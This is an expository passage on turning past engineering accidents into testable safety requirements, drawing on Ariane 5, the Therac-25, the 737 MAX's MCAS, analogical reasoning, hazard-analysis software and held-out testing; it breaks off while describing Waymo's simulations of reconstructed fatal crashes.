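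Experts agreed on most of the facts about the loss of the first Ariane 5 rocket but disagreed about the lesson. On 4 June 1996, the European launcher veered off course and broke up about 40 seconds after its flight sequence began. Its inertial reference system, which measured the rocket's position and motion, used software from Ariane 4. One function aligned the system before launch and kept running for a while after lift-off, although this served no purpose on Ariane 5. Ariane 5 built up horizontal speed much faster than Ariane 4, and a number related to that speed exceeded 32,767, the maximum for the 16-bit integer meant to hold it. The resulting error shut down the unit. The backup, which ran the same software, had shut down a moment earlier. The flight computer then interpreted diagnostic data as flight data and swung the engine nozzles as far as they would go.

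An inquiry board under the mathematician Jacques-Louis Lions blamed specification and design errors in the reference system, and inadequate analysis and testing. The developers had examined seven conversions that could overflow and protected four. They left the other three unprotected, partly to limit the load on the processor, because they believed those values would stay small, as they did on Ariane 4. In the terms of the level-crossing example, the program still did what its designers intended, but a domain assumption had become false. The board recommended switching off the alignment function after lift-off, requiring every sensor to keep sending its best available data, and testing with realistic flight data.

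In *Design by Contract: The Lessons of Ariane* (1997), Jean-Marc Jézéquel and Bertrand Meyer argued instead that the basic mistake was to reuse a routine without a precise statement of the conditions under which it worked. In a contract, the programmer writes such conditions into the code, in this case that the horizontal value must not exceed a stated maximum. The team reusing the software would then have known what to check, which Jézéquel and Meyer concluded would probably have prevented the loss.

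The engineer Ken Garlington disagreed in a published critique. He pointed out that someone would still have had to compare the stated maximum with Ariane 5's trajectory, which the project partners had agreed to leave out of the reference system's specification. Tests would not have exposed a violation of the contract either, since nobody ran them with the new trajectory. A check in flight would have detected the error, but without a better way to handle it, the program would still have shut down. The check would also have used processor time that the developers were trying to save.

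| Reading | Requirement | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Inquiry board | A fault in a function that the flight doesn't need must not interrupt the unit's flight data. | Trigger a fault in each such function during a simulated flight. |
| Jézéquel and Meyer | Every reused routine has a stated range of inputs, and the new system stays within it. | Compare each range with the values expected on the new trajectory. |
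| Garlington | Nobody accepts a reused unit before it has run through the new trajectory. | Run the real unit in a simulation of the complete flight. |

Any of these requirements would have prevented the loss if people had followed it, so the accident alone is not enough to choose between them. They differ in what else they would prevent. A unit that keeps sending usable data after a fault can survive errors nobody predicted. Stated ranges help only with quantities somebody thought to limit, and simulation helps only with flights somebody thought to run. Garlington makes a strong objection to the claim that a contract alone would have saved the rocket. But the board found no explanation in the source code for leaving the three conversions unprotected, so writing the limit there would at least have made the assumption easier to find.

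### Five accidents and three principles

Holloway, of NASA, and Johnson, of the University of Glasgow, wanted lessons for flight control systems more advanced than any then in service, including systems that adapt to damage. They chose to examine five accidents in the United States because they were among the worst loss-of-control accidents of the previous two decades. They took the NTSB's reports as fully authoritative and accurate.

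| Accident | What went wrong | Main use in their argument |
|---|---|---|
| United 232 (1989) | Engine debris disabled the hydraulic controls. | The system should do at least as well as a good pilot. |
| USAir 427 (1994) | The rudder probably moved opposite to the command. | The system should do at least as well as a good pilot. |
| Alaska 261 (2000) | Worn threads in the stabilizer mechanism failed. | The system needs accurate information about the aircraft. |
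| American 587 (2001) | Rudder movements overloaded the tail fin. | Pilots need to understand the system. |
| Air Midwest 5481 (2003) | A wrongly rigged elevator and a rearward load made the aircraft uncontrollable. | The system needs accurate information about the aircraft. |

Their three principles concern the safety case, a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The safety case should contain evidence that the control system will have accurate and timely information about the aircraft's condition. It should also argue that pilots receive enough information to understand what the system can do, and that the system will perform at least as safely as a good pilot.

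The support for these principles is uneven. Holloway and Johnson see some support for the first in all five accidents, and the strongest in flights 261 and 5481, where the crews didn't know about mechanical faults until it was too late. But they doubt that any control system could have recovered flight 261 once the stabilizer had failed completely. They think a system with data on the elevator's real travel and the centre of gravity might have prevented the flight 5481 accident. The principle about pilots' understanding is supported mainly by flight 587.

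The comparison with a good pilot has direct support only from flight 232, whose crew saved over 60% of the people on board. The pilots of flight 427 did not regain control, so for that flight Holloway and Johnson rely on procedures that others worked out afterwards. It is also unclear who counts as a good pilot. The NTSB wrote that the crew of flight 232 "greatly exceeded reasonable expectations", which would make them a very high standard, and the flight doesn't show how an ordinary competent crew would have done.

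Holloway and Johnson don't claim to have proved that the principles apply. They want researchers to examine more accidents, as well as incidents in which crews kept or regained control. They also want researchers to develop a way to assess whether a particular system satisfies the principles, because without one a manufacturer could agree with all three and not change anything.

### Too narrow and too broad

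Take the principle that the control system needs accurate information about the aircraft. After flight 5481 an engineer might write:

*On a Beechcraft 1900D, mechanics shall measure the elevator's downward travel after every adjustment of its control cables.*

This is easy to check and might well have prevented that crash, but it applies to one part of one aircraft type. A similar fault in an aileron, or in an aircraft without cables, falls outside it. At the other extreme is a sentence close to the principle itself:

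*The control system shall have accurate and timely information about the state of the aircraft.*

Nobody could object to this, and no test could show that a design fails it, because it doesn't mention which information, how accurate or by when. A usable requirement lies somewhere between them:

*Before every take-off, the control system shall move each control surface through its full range, measure the movement at the surface itself, and calculate the centre of gravity from sensors in the landing gear. If any surface falls more than 1° short of its specified travel, or the centre of gravity is outside the certified limits, the system shall warn the crew and block take-off mode.*

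The 1° figure is invented, and a real project would have to justify its own. To check compliance, engineers could restrict the elevator of a test aircraft to 7° of downward travel and see whether the system gives a warning. They could then restore full travel, load the aircraft too far aft, and check for a warning again. They would also run the system on an aircraft with neither fault, because crews learn to ignore a system that keeps giving false warnings. Finally, they would disconnect a sensor to see what the system does when its measurements are wrong.

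This requirement is more precise than the general principle but has less evidence behind it. All five accidents gave some support to the principle, but only flight 5481 supports the requirement. The controls on flight 232 worked until the engine broke up in the air, and those on flight 587 moved as the first officer commanded. A check before take-off would not have measured the wear in flight 261's threads, and the rudder valve on flight 427 most likely jammed in flight. The engineer would need separate requirements for wear and for faults that develop in the air, each with its own evidence.

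Software teams often write requirements too narrowly after a failure. For *Learning From Software Failures*, Anandayuvaraj, Lund and colleagues (2025) interviewed engineers at a national space research centre. One engineer complained that the same problems kept returning because his group produced a "scenario based" solution each time when it needed a generic one. The fix worked for the project that had failed, but another project then met the same problem in a slightly different place.

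Searching for precedents raises the same difficulty. Jefferson, Chung and Kletz, in *Learning the Lessons from Past Accidents*, describe a chemical engineer who finds very few cases when she searches an accident database for sulphuric acid, and many more when she searches for "acid", including some in which the acidity had nothing to do with the accident. Their prototype therefore stores each chemical's name, family and relevant properties. It first searches for the same chemical, equipment and operation, then relaxes one or more of these conditions at a time.

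One case shows how general a requirement should be. A man collapsed while cleaning sludge out of a tanker that had carried benzene, although his colleagues had tested the air before he went in. Removing the sludge had released trapped benzene. "Test the air before entering a benzene tanker" is too narrow a requirement, and his colleagues had done roughly that anyway. "Ventilate confined spaces" is sound advice, but many companies already follow it. The less familiar lesson is that sludge can release trapped gas when disturbed, so workers need to keep testing the air while they clean. Because this lesson is about how the gas is released, it applies to any chemical that sludge can trap.

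### Software that drafts hazards and requirements

Several research groups have tried to automate parts of this work. *Using Ontologies and Machine Learning for Hazard Identification and Safety Analysis* (Daramola, Stålhane and colleagues, 2013) presents KROSA, a tool for hazard and operability studies. In these studies, a team of experts goes through a design and asks what would happen if, say, a flow were too high or a signal came too late. A study can take four to eight people between one and eight weeks. KROSA picks out parts of the written requirements that deserve attention, then uses case-based reasoning to retrieve earlier studies with similar contexts and guidewords. The expert can reuse their causes, consequences and safeguards in whole or in part.

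The tool works best with requirements written in fixed templates, such as "If <condition>, the <system> shall <action>". The pre-take-off requirement for aircraft roughly follows this pattern. The writer must name a condition and an action to fill in the template, but the condition she chooses may still be vague.

To test KROSA, Daramola and colleagues compared its suggestions with those of four safety experts on a steam boiler, a cruise control and a railway lock. KROSA found 50% to 78% of the items an expert had chosen, and the expert agreed with 33% to 100% of its suggestions, depending on the system and the expert. The experts also disagreed with one another, so no tool could have matched them all perfectly. The figures are somewhat inflated because the researchers had improved the tool's descriptions of the systems after an earlier round. They also measure only how well KROSA finds places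 to look for hazards, not whether the retrieved studies lead to good requirements. Three engineers at the company ABB rated the tool 4.08 out of 5 for reuse but 2.7 for correctness.

Newer tools use language models. In *Towards Automated Safety Requirements Derivation Using Agent-based RAG*, Balu, Geissler and colleagues (2025) had GPT-3.5, by then an old model, write safety requirements for a self-driving system, starting from known weaknesses instead of accidents. They scored its answers by their similarity to 58 written by experts. Giving the model safety standards and design documents barely changed the scores, although some answers became more specific. In one expert answer, poor camera performance in moderate rain "shall not lead to an incorrect estimation" of where other vehicles are. An engineer couldn't test this without knowing how large an error counts as incorrect, so a model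 can score well by imitating a requirement that can't be checked.

*Traceable LLM-Generated Hazard Scenarios for Operational Safety Analysis of Aviation Systems* (Mascia, Pietrantuono and colleagues, 2026) describes HaGen, a tool that draws on reports of actual events in NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System. An analyst names an outcome, such as a declared emergency, and a language model produces contributing factors and a story that connects them. The researchers sampled about 10,000 reports and kept a fifth for evaluation. They tried three small language models in 12 configurations, with 200 attempts each.

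Further training on past reports mostly made the models worse. Without example reports in the prompt, the retrained models failed in 86% to 98% of attempts, often because they described a different outcome from the one requested. The researchers preferred a version of Llama, Meta's model, without further training and with three past reports in its prompt, which failed in 13% of attempts. To measure realism, they compared each scenario with the most similar report in the evaluation set, on a scale from 0 (identical factors) to 1 (nothing in common). This version averaged 0.54 and did about as well as older search and causal methods that don't write stories. All of them beat random choice.

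In a combined version, HaGen+, an evolutionary search chooses the factors and the language model writes only the story. This removed the invalid outputs and made the quality of the stories more even. The search favours factors with a high plausibility score. For a scenario with *p* causes, Mascia and colleagues count the groups of one cause, two causes and so on that have already occurred with the chosen outcome. They divide each count by the number of possible groups of that size and add up the results:

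π = δ₁ / C(p, 1) + δ₂ / C(p, 2) + … + δₚ / C(p, p)

Here δₖ is the number of groups of *k* causes with a precedent, and C(p, k) is the number of possible groups of that size. The paper also presents a shorter formula as equivalent, but on the paper's own example the longer formula gives 1.5 and the shorter one gives 2/3. The figures below use the longer formula because it matches the paper's explanation and worked answer.

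Suppose a scenario combines icing with a misunderstanding on the radio. If earlier reports include both causes together, with the same outcome, the score is 2/2 + 1/1 = 2, the maximum. If each cause has occurred with that outcome but never in the same report, the score is 2/2 + 0/1 = 1. If only the misunderstanding has occurred with that outcome, the score is 1/2 + 0/1 = 0.5. With four causes the maximum is 4, but the score can't exceed 1.5 if one cause has no precedent, however well documented the other three are.

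So the score rewards combinations that have already happened, though the search requires each scenario to differ a little from past events. A new mixture of familiar causes can be useful to an analyst, and Mascia and colleagues say that this is what they mean by "novel", not unknown kinds of failure. They also warn that the reports mostly describe events that people survived. HaGen is therefore a reasonable aid for finding gaps in a list of known hazards, but a poor guide to a machine that can fail in ways no pilot has reported.

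### Whether engineers use the lesson

A good requirement helps only if designers follow it. *Incorporating Failure Knowledge into Design Decisions for IoT Systems* (Anandayuvaraj, Thulluri and colleagues, 2023) tested whether stories of past failures influence design. In the study, 21 computer engineering students made eight design choices for a warehouse full of robots, such as whether to pay for a second collision sensor. Seven students received no help, eight read two design guidelines, and six read the same guidelines together with the failures behind them: two fatal airliner crashes linked to a system that relied on one sensor, and the remote hacking of a car.

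The three groups made equally good choices but gave different reasons. Students who had read guidelines or stories mentioned how critical a part was almost twice as often as students who had read neither. The story group mentioned safety most often, and the group with only the guidelines mentioned it least often. The story group also misjudged how critical a part was more often than the guideline group, perhaps because reading about crashes had made them overcautious. The researchers call these results conjectures. With six to eight students per group, the experiment could have detected only a very large effect on the choices, so it doesn't show that stories make no difference to designs.

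Anandayuvaraj, Lund and colleagues interviewed ten software engineers at the space research centre, two of them co-authors of the study, and held five interviews at other organizations. None of the ten described a formal process for learning from failures, and half said that nobody wrote the lessons down. All ten had seen the same kinds of failure more than once. They relied heavily on one senior colleague, who mentioned a questionnaire for applying old lessons to new requirements but said that people didn't always use it. He recalled a project manager who rang because a satellite wouldn't start. He recognized the fault because his group had fixed it three months earlier.

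The engineers blamed a lack of time, though several conceded that repeating old mistakes took time too. Staff turnover made matters worse because unrecorded knowledge left with the people who had it. But after one recurring problem, a team wrote a short guideline on what to do and avoid. People who joined later followed it, and the problem did not come back.

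## Deciding whether an old failure applies to a new system

A lesson from an accident applies to a new machine only if the same failure can happen there, and how similar the machines look is a poor guide to that. In the collision at the two-track crossing, the barriers rose behind one train and a car drove out in front of another. A crossing with the same barriers, controller and traffic but only one track can't fail in this way. The lesson does apply to a factory gate that unlocks as soon as one robot arm stops, even though a second arm is still moving behind it. Like the crossing's controller, the gate's controller opens a barrier when one danger has passed without checking for another.

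### Which likenesses count

An argument from analogy starts with known similarities between an old system and a new one, and concludes that the new one probably shares some further feature of the old one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) gives a weak example from the philosopher Thomas Reid. He argued in 1785 that other planets may be inhabited because, like the Earth, they orbit the sun and turn on an axis, and several have moons.

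John Stuart Mill thought every similarity adds a little probability to the conclusion unless we know it is irrelevant. An engineer who counted similarities would apply the collision report to the single-track crossing but not to the factory gate. In *The Material Theory of Induction*, the philosopher John Norton calls an argument from similarity alone "bare analogy" and notes that it supports far too many conclusions.

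In 1983 the psychologist Dedre Gentner proposed a theory of which similarities people carry over from one system to another. When a teacher compares an atom to the solar system, pupils carry over a set of connected relations: the sun attracts the planets and is much heavier than they are, so they go round it. They don't conclude that the nucleus is yellow. Gentner argued that people prefer relations that are connected like this, especially by cause and effect. An earlier form of the idea comes from the mathematician George Polya, whom Gentner (2025) quotes in *Analogy* as saying that two systems are analogous if they "agree in clearly definable relations of their respective parts".

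Gentner's theory describes how people understand analogies, but people can understand an analogy and still draw a false conclusion from it. Mary Hesse, a philosopher of science, studied when the conclusion deserves belief. She listed the features of the two systems in two columns, calling similarities between the columns horizontal relations and connections between features within a column vertical relations. She required the vertical relations to be causal. Reid's argument has good horizontal relations, but he had no evidence that a moon or a spinning planet helps to produce life. Hesse also rejected an analogy if the new system is known to lack something essential to the cause.

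Paul Bartha sets similar conditions in his 2010 book *By Parallel Reasoning*. The person making the argument must state how the known similarities are connected to the conclusion in the old system. There must also be some reason to think the same connection could hold in the new system, and no known difference that would break it.

Courts reason in much this way. In 1932 the House of Lords held the maker of a bottle of ginger beer liable to a woman who fell ill because it contained a dead snail. The reasons were that the maker could foresee harm from carelessness and that she had no chance to examine the contents. A later court extended the principle to engineers whose negligent repair made a lift collapse. But the principle did not help a workman injured by a defective crane, because he had been able to examine the crane and knew about its defects. A crane resembles a bottle of ginger beer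 as much as a lift does, but the crane case came out differently because one of the reasons for the original decision was missing.

Norton doubts that any general scheme can identify which differences between two systems matter. *Norton's material theory of analogy* (Bartha, 2020) summarizes his view that each analogy is justified by a particular fact about the two systems. For the crossing and the factory gate, that fact is how their controllers determine when to open. If Norton is right, a checklist can remind an engineer to look for such a fact, but she still needs to understand controllers to find it.

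Even a good analogy makes its conclusion only plausible, meaning worth taking seriously before anyone has tested it. If a past failure could plausibly happen in the new system, that is often enough reason for the engineer to investigate and perhaps add a safeguard. But if the new system is plausibly as safe as an old one, she still has to show that it is.

### The Therac-25's missing interlocks

The accidents with the Therac-25 radiotherapy machine involved a reassuring analogy of this kind. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (1993), by Nancy Leveson and Clark Turner, examines them. The machine treated patients with either electrons or X-rays. To make X-rays, it needed an electron beam about a hundred times stronger and had to put a metal target and a filter between the beam and the patient. If the strong beam came on without them, the patient received a massive overdose.

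The earlier Therac-20 had independent protective circuits and mechanical interlocks to prevent overdoses. Its manufacturer, Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), decided not to duplicate all of them on the Therac-25 and relied more on software, some of it reused from earlier machines. Between June 1985 and January 1987, the Therac-25 gave six patients massive overdoses, and at least three died as a result.

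In two of the accidents, at a hospital in Tyler, Texas, the operator typed the code for X-rays by mistake and quickly corrected it to electrons. If she finished the correction within about eight seconds, while the machine was still setting its magnets, part of the software did not register the change.

The Therac-20's software had a related error. A physicist in Chicago had noticed that whenever a new class of students started using the machine, fuses blew and circuit breakers tripped. After the Tyler accidents, he traced this to the unusual ways the students typed and edited their entries. On the Therac-20 the error was only a nuisance because the hardware shut off the beam.

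The older machine's good record was evidence about the software and the interlocks together. AECL kept much of the software but removed some of the interlocks, so the record provided very little evidence about the new machine. The company left programming errors out of its 1983 safety analysis. It assumed that extensive testing had reduced them and noted that software doesn't wear out. Ariane 5's developers later made a similar mistake when they reused software from Ariane 4.

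### How people come to prefer a convenient analogy

People can overlook an interlock by accident. Often, though, they want a particular answer before they start comparing cases. If they choose a precedent because it supports that answer, they are using a convenient analogy.

Deciding whether an old failure applies to a new system usually begins with a case that comes easily to mind. In experiments that Gentner published with Mary Jo Rattermann and Kenneth Forbus in 1993, people recalled earlier stories mainly because of shared surface features, although the same people judged stories with matching causal structure to be better analogies. Someone who likes the conclusion the first case suggests has little reason to look for another. They then notice further similarities, and colleagues who want the same conclusion don't ask about the differences.

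Yuen Foong Khong's *Analogies at War* (1992) examines the analogies American officials used in 1965, when President Lyndon Johnson's government began a sustained bombing campaign against North Vietnam and then sent large numbers of ground troops to the South. Johnson's advisers compared the situation to Munich in 1938, where Britain and France gave in to Hitler; to the Korean War; and to the French defeat at Dien Bien Phu in Vietnam in 1954. The comparison with Korea had the most influence. It suggested that the North was committing aggression against the South, that the stakes were high, and that American troops could stop the aggression.

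George Ball, the under secretary of state, objected in October 1964 that South Vietnam was not Korea. In Korea, the United States had fought with a United Nations mandate to defend a stable government after a regular army openly crossed the border. South Vietnam was fighting an insurgency and had one weak government after another. These differences affected the main reason for expecting intervention to work, but they did not change the policy.

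Khong argues that the Korea analogy shaped the officials' decisions, and that they weren't just using it to sell a war they had already chosen, as a sceptic would say. They used the analogy in private as well as in public, and it helps to explain the form of intervention they chose. China had entered the Korean War when American forces approached its border, and Johnson rejected heavier bombing that might have provoked China again, although such bombing would have suited someone who only wanted an excuse to fight. If Khong is right, most of these officials believed their analogy. That makes a convenient analogy harder to detect, because honest people can't identify one by checking whether they are sincere.

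Richard Neustadt and Ernest May taught government officials at Harvard to use history more carefully. In *Thinking in Time* (1986), they recommend that officials make lists before discussing what to do. Officials first list what is known, what is unclear and what is presumed about the present situation. They then list the similarities and differences between the present and any past case that people mention.

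A warning based on a weak analogy can do harm, as the swine flu scare of 1976 shows. Several recruits at Fort Dix, an army base in New Jersey, caught an unusual influenza, and one died. Health officials thought of the pandemic of 1918, which had killed tens of millions of people. They knew that the virus had spread among the recruits and seemed related to the one from 1918, but they didn't know whether it could spread outside the base. The idea that it would be as deadly as the 1918 virus was a presumption. The government vaccinated more than 40 million people, but no epidemic came, and it stopped the programme in December after reports that linked the vaccine to a rare form of paralysis.

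Neustadt and May also recommend a question that Russell Alexander, a public health professor, asked his colleagues during the scare. He asked what new evidence would persuade them to stockpile the vaccine instead of giving it to everyone, and they had no ready answer. The question helps because a person has to answer it before the evidence arrives.

### The tanker and the 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing all 346 people on board. In both accidents, a faulty sensor triggered new flight control software, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). Boeing had already used an MCAS on the KC-46, a military tanker it developed from the 767.

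The MAX needed MCAS because its larger engines sat further forward and higher than those of the previous 737. At a high angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air, this tended to push the nose up further. In one test manoeuvre, the control column also slackened when the rules required a smooth increase in force. MCAS corrected this by moving the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing on the tail, to push the nose down.

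Accounts differ on how Boeing used the tanker in its dealings with the US regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026), in *Unsafe at any AUC*, write that Boeing presented MCAS's success on the tanker to regulators as sufficient evidence. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, whose investigators had access to the certification documents, reports in *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) that Boeing instead presented MCAS as an addition to Speed Trim, an existing system on the 737. According to minutes of a 2013 meeting, the reason was that "there may be greater certification and training impact" if Boeing emphasized that MCAS was new.

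The comparison with Speed Trim was convenient but also technically accurate, since MCAS is part of that system. Boeing told the House Committee that it had repeatedly mentioned MCAS by name to the FAA and described it as new. The Committee accepted that Boeing sometimes did so, but found that the company played down MCAS's importance.

The tanker seems to have mainly influenced Boeing's own engineers. The FAA set up the Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel of experts from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities, to review the certification. The panel's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) reports that the engineers did not consider MCAS "new or novel", partly because it was already operating on the tanker. The panel thought they should have, because the two versions differed in important ways. The House Committee describes four of the differences.

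| | KC-46 tanker | 737 MAX before the crashes |
|---|---|---|
| Angle-of-attack sensors that supply MCAS | At least two | One at a time |
| Movements of the stabilizer | One per activation | Repeated |
| Power to push the nose down | Limited | Up to 2.5° of stabilizer movement |
| How pilots stop it | Pull back on the column | Carry out the procedure for a runaway stabilizer |

The MAX version of MCAS was at first closer to the tanker's. It could move the stabilizer by at most 0.6° and worked only at high speed and in conditions that airline pilots rarely meet. In March 2016, after test pilots found that the aircraft handled badly near a stall at low speed, Boeing extended MCAS to low speeds and raised the limit to 2.5°.

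Boeing's analysis of single and multiple failures used an earlier revision of the software requirements, which contained only high-speed values, like the tanker's. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found no documented safety analysis of any later revision. Boeing had decided that high speed was the critical case, so it did not think the low-speed values required a new analysis. When the MAX entered service, the system in the analysis was much more like the tanker's than the one on the aircraft.

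The 737 MAX used the same angle-of-attack sensors as the previous 737. The rules for a modified aircraft focused on the parts that change and the parts that a change affects, and MCAS did not affect the sensors. But MCAS relied on their readings, so a wrong reading could now move the stabilizer. Boeing had carried over its old assumptions about how crews would respond to a wrong reading without formally checking them. Two systems with identical hardware can therefore seem more alike than they are when something new depends on that hardware.

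### Dismissing a precedent because the new system is different

People can also reject a sound precedent by pointing to any difference. In June 1965 McGeorge Bundy, Johnson's national security adviser, wrote a memorandum on whether the French defeat in Vietnam was a useful analogy. He concluded that the American position was not fundamentally similar, because France had fought a colonial war with unstable governments and a divided public at home. These differences were real, but they were mostly about French politics. They did not address Ball's main worry, which was that no foreign army, however large, had shown it could win a guerrilla war in jungle among people who refused to cooperate.

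AECL made a comparable mistake with its own machine. After a Therac-25 overdose in Hamilton, Ontario, in July 1985, its engineers could not reproduce the fault. They suspected a switch that sensed the position of the turntable carrying the target and filter, changed that part of the design, and claimed an enormous improvement in safety. In December the machine injured a patient in Yakima, Washington. AECL told the hospital that the Therac-25 could not have caused the damage and that there had apparently been no similar cases. But because AECL didn't know what had caused the Hamilton overdose, it couldn't know whether the design change had removed the cause.

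A difference between the old and new systems justifies setting a precedent aside only if it removes a condition necessary for the failure. Having a new switch or using machine learning is not enough by itself. Kroll and colleagues complain that many people who work on AI safety wrongly treat the technology as completely novel. Claims of novelty deserve the same scrutiny as claims of similarity, because a manufacturer may call the same system familiar to resist a regulator's request for more tests and unprecedented to dismiss an old accident.

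### A test for transfer

An engineer can turn these ideas into six steps, which work both for warnings from past failures and for reassurance from past successes:

1. State the mechanism that produced the old outcome, in a sentence or two that mention causes.
2. List every condition the mechanism needs, including safeguards and habits that nobody wrote down.
3. Check each condition in the target system, and mark it as present, absent or unknown.
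4. Name the difference most likely to break the mechanism, and explain why it does or doesn't.
5. Find the best precedent that points the other way.
6. Have someone with no stake in the answer choose cases independently, before seeing the ones the team prefers.

Suppose Boeing had applied the test in March 2016 to the claim that MCAS would be safe on the MAX because it was safe on the tanker. The test requires stating what kept a false activation on the tanker from becoming a loss. The tanker's system could push the nose down only once, its power was limited, the pilot could stop it by pulling back on the column, and it did not depend on a single sensor. Boeing had designed both aircraft, so it could have found without an experiment that the redesigned MAX met none of these four conditions.

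The fourth step should name the single sensor as the difference. The other three differences do harm only when MCAS activates wrongly, and on the MAX one bad sensor was enough to cause that. Boeing relied on the crew to step in and assumed that pilots would respond within four seconds. MCAS moved the stabilizer at 0.27° a second, so in that time it would move it 4 × 0.27 = 1.08°. If the crew took a little over nine seconds, it would move it the full 2.5°. In a simulator in 2012, before the redesign, a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond and found the result catastrophic.

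Boeing concluded that several false activations of MCAS were no more dangerous than one because the crew would return the aircraft to balanced flight after each. If the crew did not fully do so, each activation would add to the effect of the last. On the first aircraft to crash, MCAS activated more than 20 times.

An Airbus accident was available as a good precedent for Boeing's MCAS. In October 2008 a Qantas A330 was cruising off Western Australia when a faulty unit sent false angle-of-attack readings to its flight computers. They twice pushed the nose down, and more than 100 people were injured. An engineer looking for outward likeness would pass over this accident, because the A330 came from another manufacturer and had a quite different control system. But the failure mechanism was similar, and it occurred even though the A330 had three sources of angle-of-attack data, where MCAS used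 one.

The sixth step would have been the hardest for Boeing. The Joint Authorities Technical Review could not establish whether the company had an independent safety group, and found that each team assessed the safety of the system it had designed.

Applied this way, the test shows that the tanker's record was no evidence that the redesigned MCAS was safe. It doesn't show that the MAX would crash. Boeing needed a new analysis of the new design to find that out. The right four conditions are also easier to list when one knows how the aircraft crashed, as Fischhoff's experiments on hindsight would suggest. However, Boeing employees asked about two of them before certification. In December 2015 one asked whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor, and in June 2016 another asked whether repeated activation was a safety issue. The FAA (2021) listed these two problems first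 among the aircraft's safety issues.

### Whether the test can change a decision

One objection is that a team will fill in the six answers after it has made up its mind. The Joint Authorities Technical Review reported a similar perception of Boeing's hazard assessments, that they documented a finished design instead of shaping it. Adding a critic may not help much. Kroll and colleagues cite experiments in which an appointed devil's advocate had limited effect when the dissent was not authentic or the group treated it as a formality. No general rule identifies which conditions matter, so a team that wants to keep its analogy can leave out any that don't fit.

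The objection applies strongly when a company has decided to mislead its regulator, but less so when the mistake is honest. People at AECL could have trusted the old software without being dishonest, and someone asked to list what had kept Therac-20 patients safe would probably have included the interlocks.

Deciding in advance what would change the answers can make them harder to adjust later. In the spirit of Alexander's question, Boeing's engineers could have agreed at the start to stop relying on the tanker if MCAS ever gained more power or worked at lower speeds. The redesign of March 2016 would then have required a new safety analysis under their own rule, which they could have broken only knowingly.

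A written comparison also gives outsiders something to challenge. FAA staff received information about MCAS piecemeal, through several documents and groups. The Joint Authorities Technical Review believed that if staff had fully understood the system, they would probably have required an issue paper, a document in which the FAA and a manufacturer settle how to handle a particular certification problem. The MAX programme produced 88 issue papers, but none was specifically about MCAS. The panel thought that one would probably have revealed that the stabilizer could overpower the elevator, which pilots use to raise the nose. The panel made this judgement after two crashes, but a single page listing the four differences would at least have given the facts to people who could act on them.

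The outsider needs access to the design and the authority to delay it. Kroll and colleagues warn that a critic without independence, information or influence can make a design look scrutinized without changing the risk. Even an independent reviewer can choose the wrong conditions, so the engineer should also test the finished requirement on past failures that she did not use to write it.

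## Testing a requirement drawn from past failures

Suppose the railway engineer has written a requirement that the barriers at the two-track crossing must stay down until both tracks are clear. She can test it in several ways, from spending an afternoon with one old report to watching the crossing in use for years. The quicker tests are worth doing because they can expose a bad requirement early, but a requirement that passes them may still be poor.

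### Replaying the accident

The engineer can start by testing the requirement against the collision that led to it. She goes through the events second by second with the new rule in force and checks whether the car and the second train still collide. If they do, perhaps because the detector on the second track reported the train too late, the requirement doesn't prevent the accident she wrote it to prevent.

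Engineers can test a requirement by replaying the failure it came from only if they can reproduce that failure. AECL could not reproduce the Therac-25 overdose in Hamilton, so it could not use replay to check its redesigned switch.

Passing a replay of this collision means very little, because she wrote the rule with the collision in mind and would have kept changing it until it passed. A rule that the crossing barriers never rise would also pass. Similarly, the three competing requirements drawn from the loss of Ariane 5 all pass a replay of that flight, and the overly narrow rule about the Beechcraft 1900D's elevator passes a replay of flight 5481.

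### Cases kept aside

A better test uses held-out cases, which are accidents that the engineer sets aside before she writes the requirement and looks at only after she finishes it. She can choose them at random. She can also split the accidents by date, writing the requirement from the older ones and testing it on the newer ones, which is a more demanding test but closer to real use.

Someone other than the engineer who wrote the requirement should judge the results, without knowing which answer she hopes for. Hindsight bias may still lead that person to overestimate how easily the requirement would have prevented an accident. The requirement fails if a held-out accident would have happened even with it in place. The engineer can then use that accident to amend the requirement, but she needs fresh cases for the next test.

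Suppose she holds out 12 accidents and the requirement would have stopped them all. Let p be its miss rate, the share of such accidents that it fails to stop. The chance of stopping all 12 is

(1 − p)¹²

With a miss rate of 10%, this chance is 0.9¹², or about 28%. A rule that misses one accident in ten would therefore get a perfect score more than a quarter of the time. For the 95% upper bound, she looks for the miss rate at which a perfect score would have only a 5% chance:

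(1 − p)¹² = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/12) ≈ 0.22

A requirement that succeeds in all 12 test cases could still miss up to about 22% of accidents. This bound falls slowly as the number of cases grows.

| Held-out cases, all stopped | 95% upper bound on the miss rate |
|---|---|
| 12 | 22% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

If the rule stops only 11 of the 12, the bound rises to 34%.

The calculation treats the past cases as independent and as a random sample of future accidents. Twelve collisions caused by the same faulty detector are closer to one independent case than to twelve. Future accidents must also resemble the past ones, and for a system with no close predecessor, nobody knows whether they will. The formula still gives 22%, but that figure only bounds how often the rule misses accidents like the past ones.

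### Ten years of fatal crashes in Chandler

Waymo, the self-driving car company owned by Alphabet, has tested its software on past crashes in this way. In *Waymo Simulated Driving Behavior in Reconstructed Fatal Crashes within an Autonomous Vehicle Operating Domain* (2021), Scanlon, Kusano and four colleagues, all from Waymo, simulated how the software would have driven in fatal crashes that occurred between 2008 and 2017 in Chandler, Arizona, where the company ran a taxi service.

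The researchers found 107 fatal crashes and obtained usable records for 91 of them. The software could replace only an ordinary car or light truck, so they excluded crashes that involved neither, such as one between a motorcycle and a lorry. They also excluded crashes on roads with speed limits above 45 miles an hour. That left 72 crashes, with 91 vehicles for the software to replace.

An outside engineering firm reconstructed each crash from police reports, photographs and other records. The firm didn't know what the reconstructions were for or that Waymo would use them. Waymo then ran the simulations itself with its software from February 2021.

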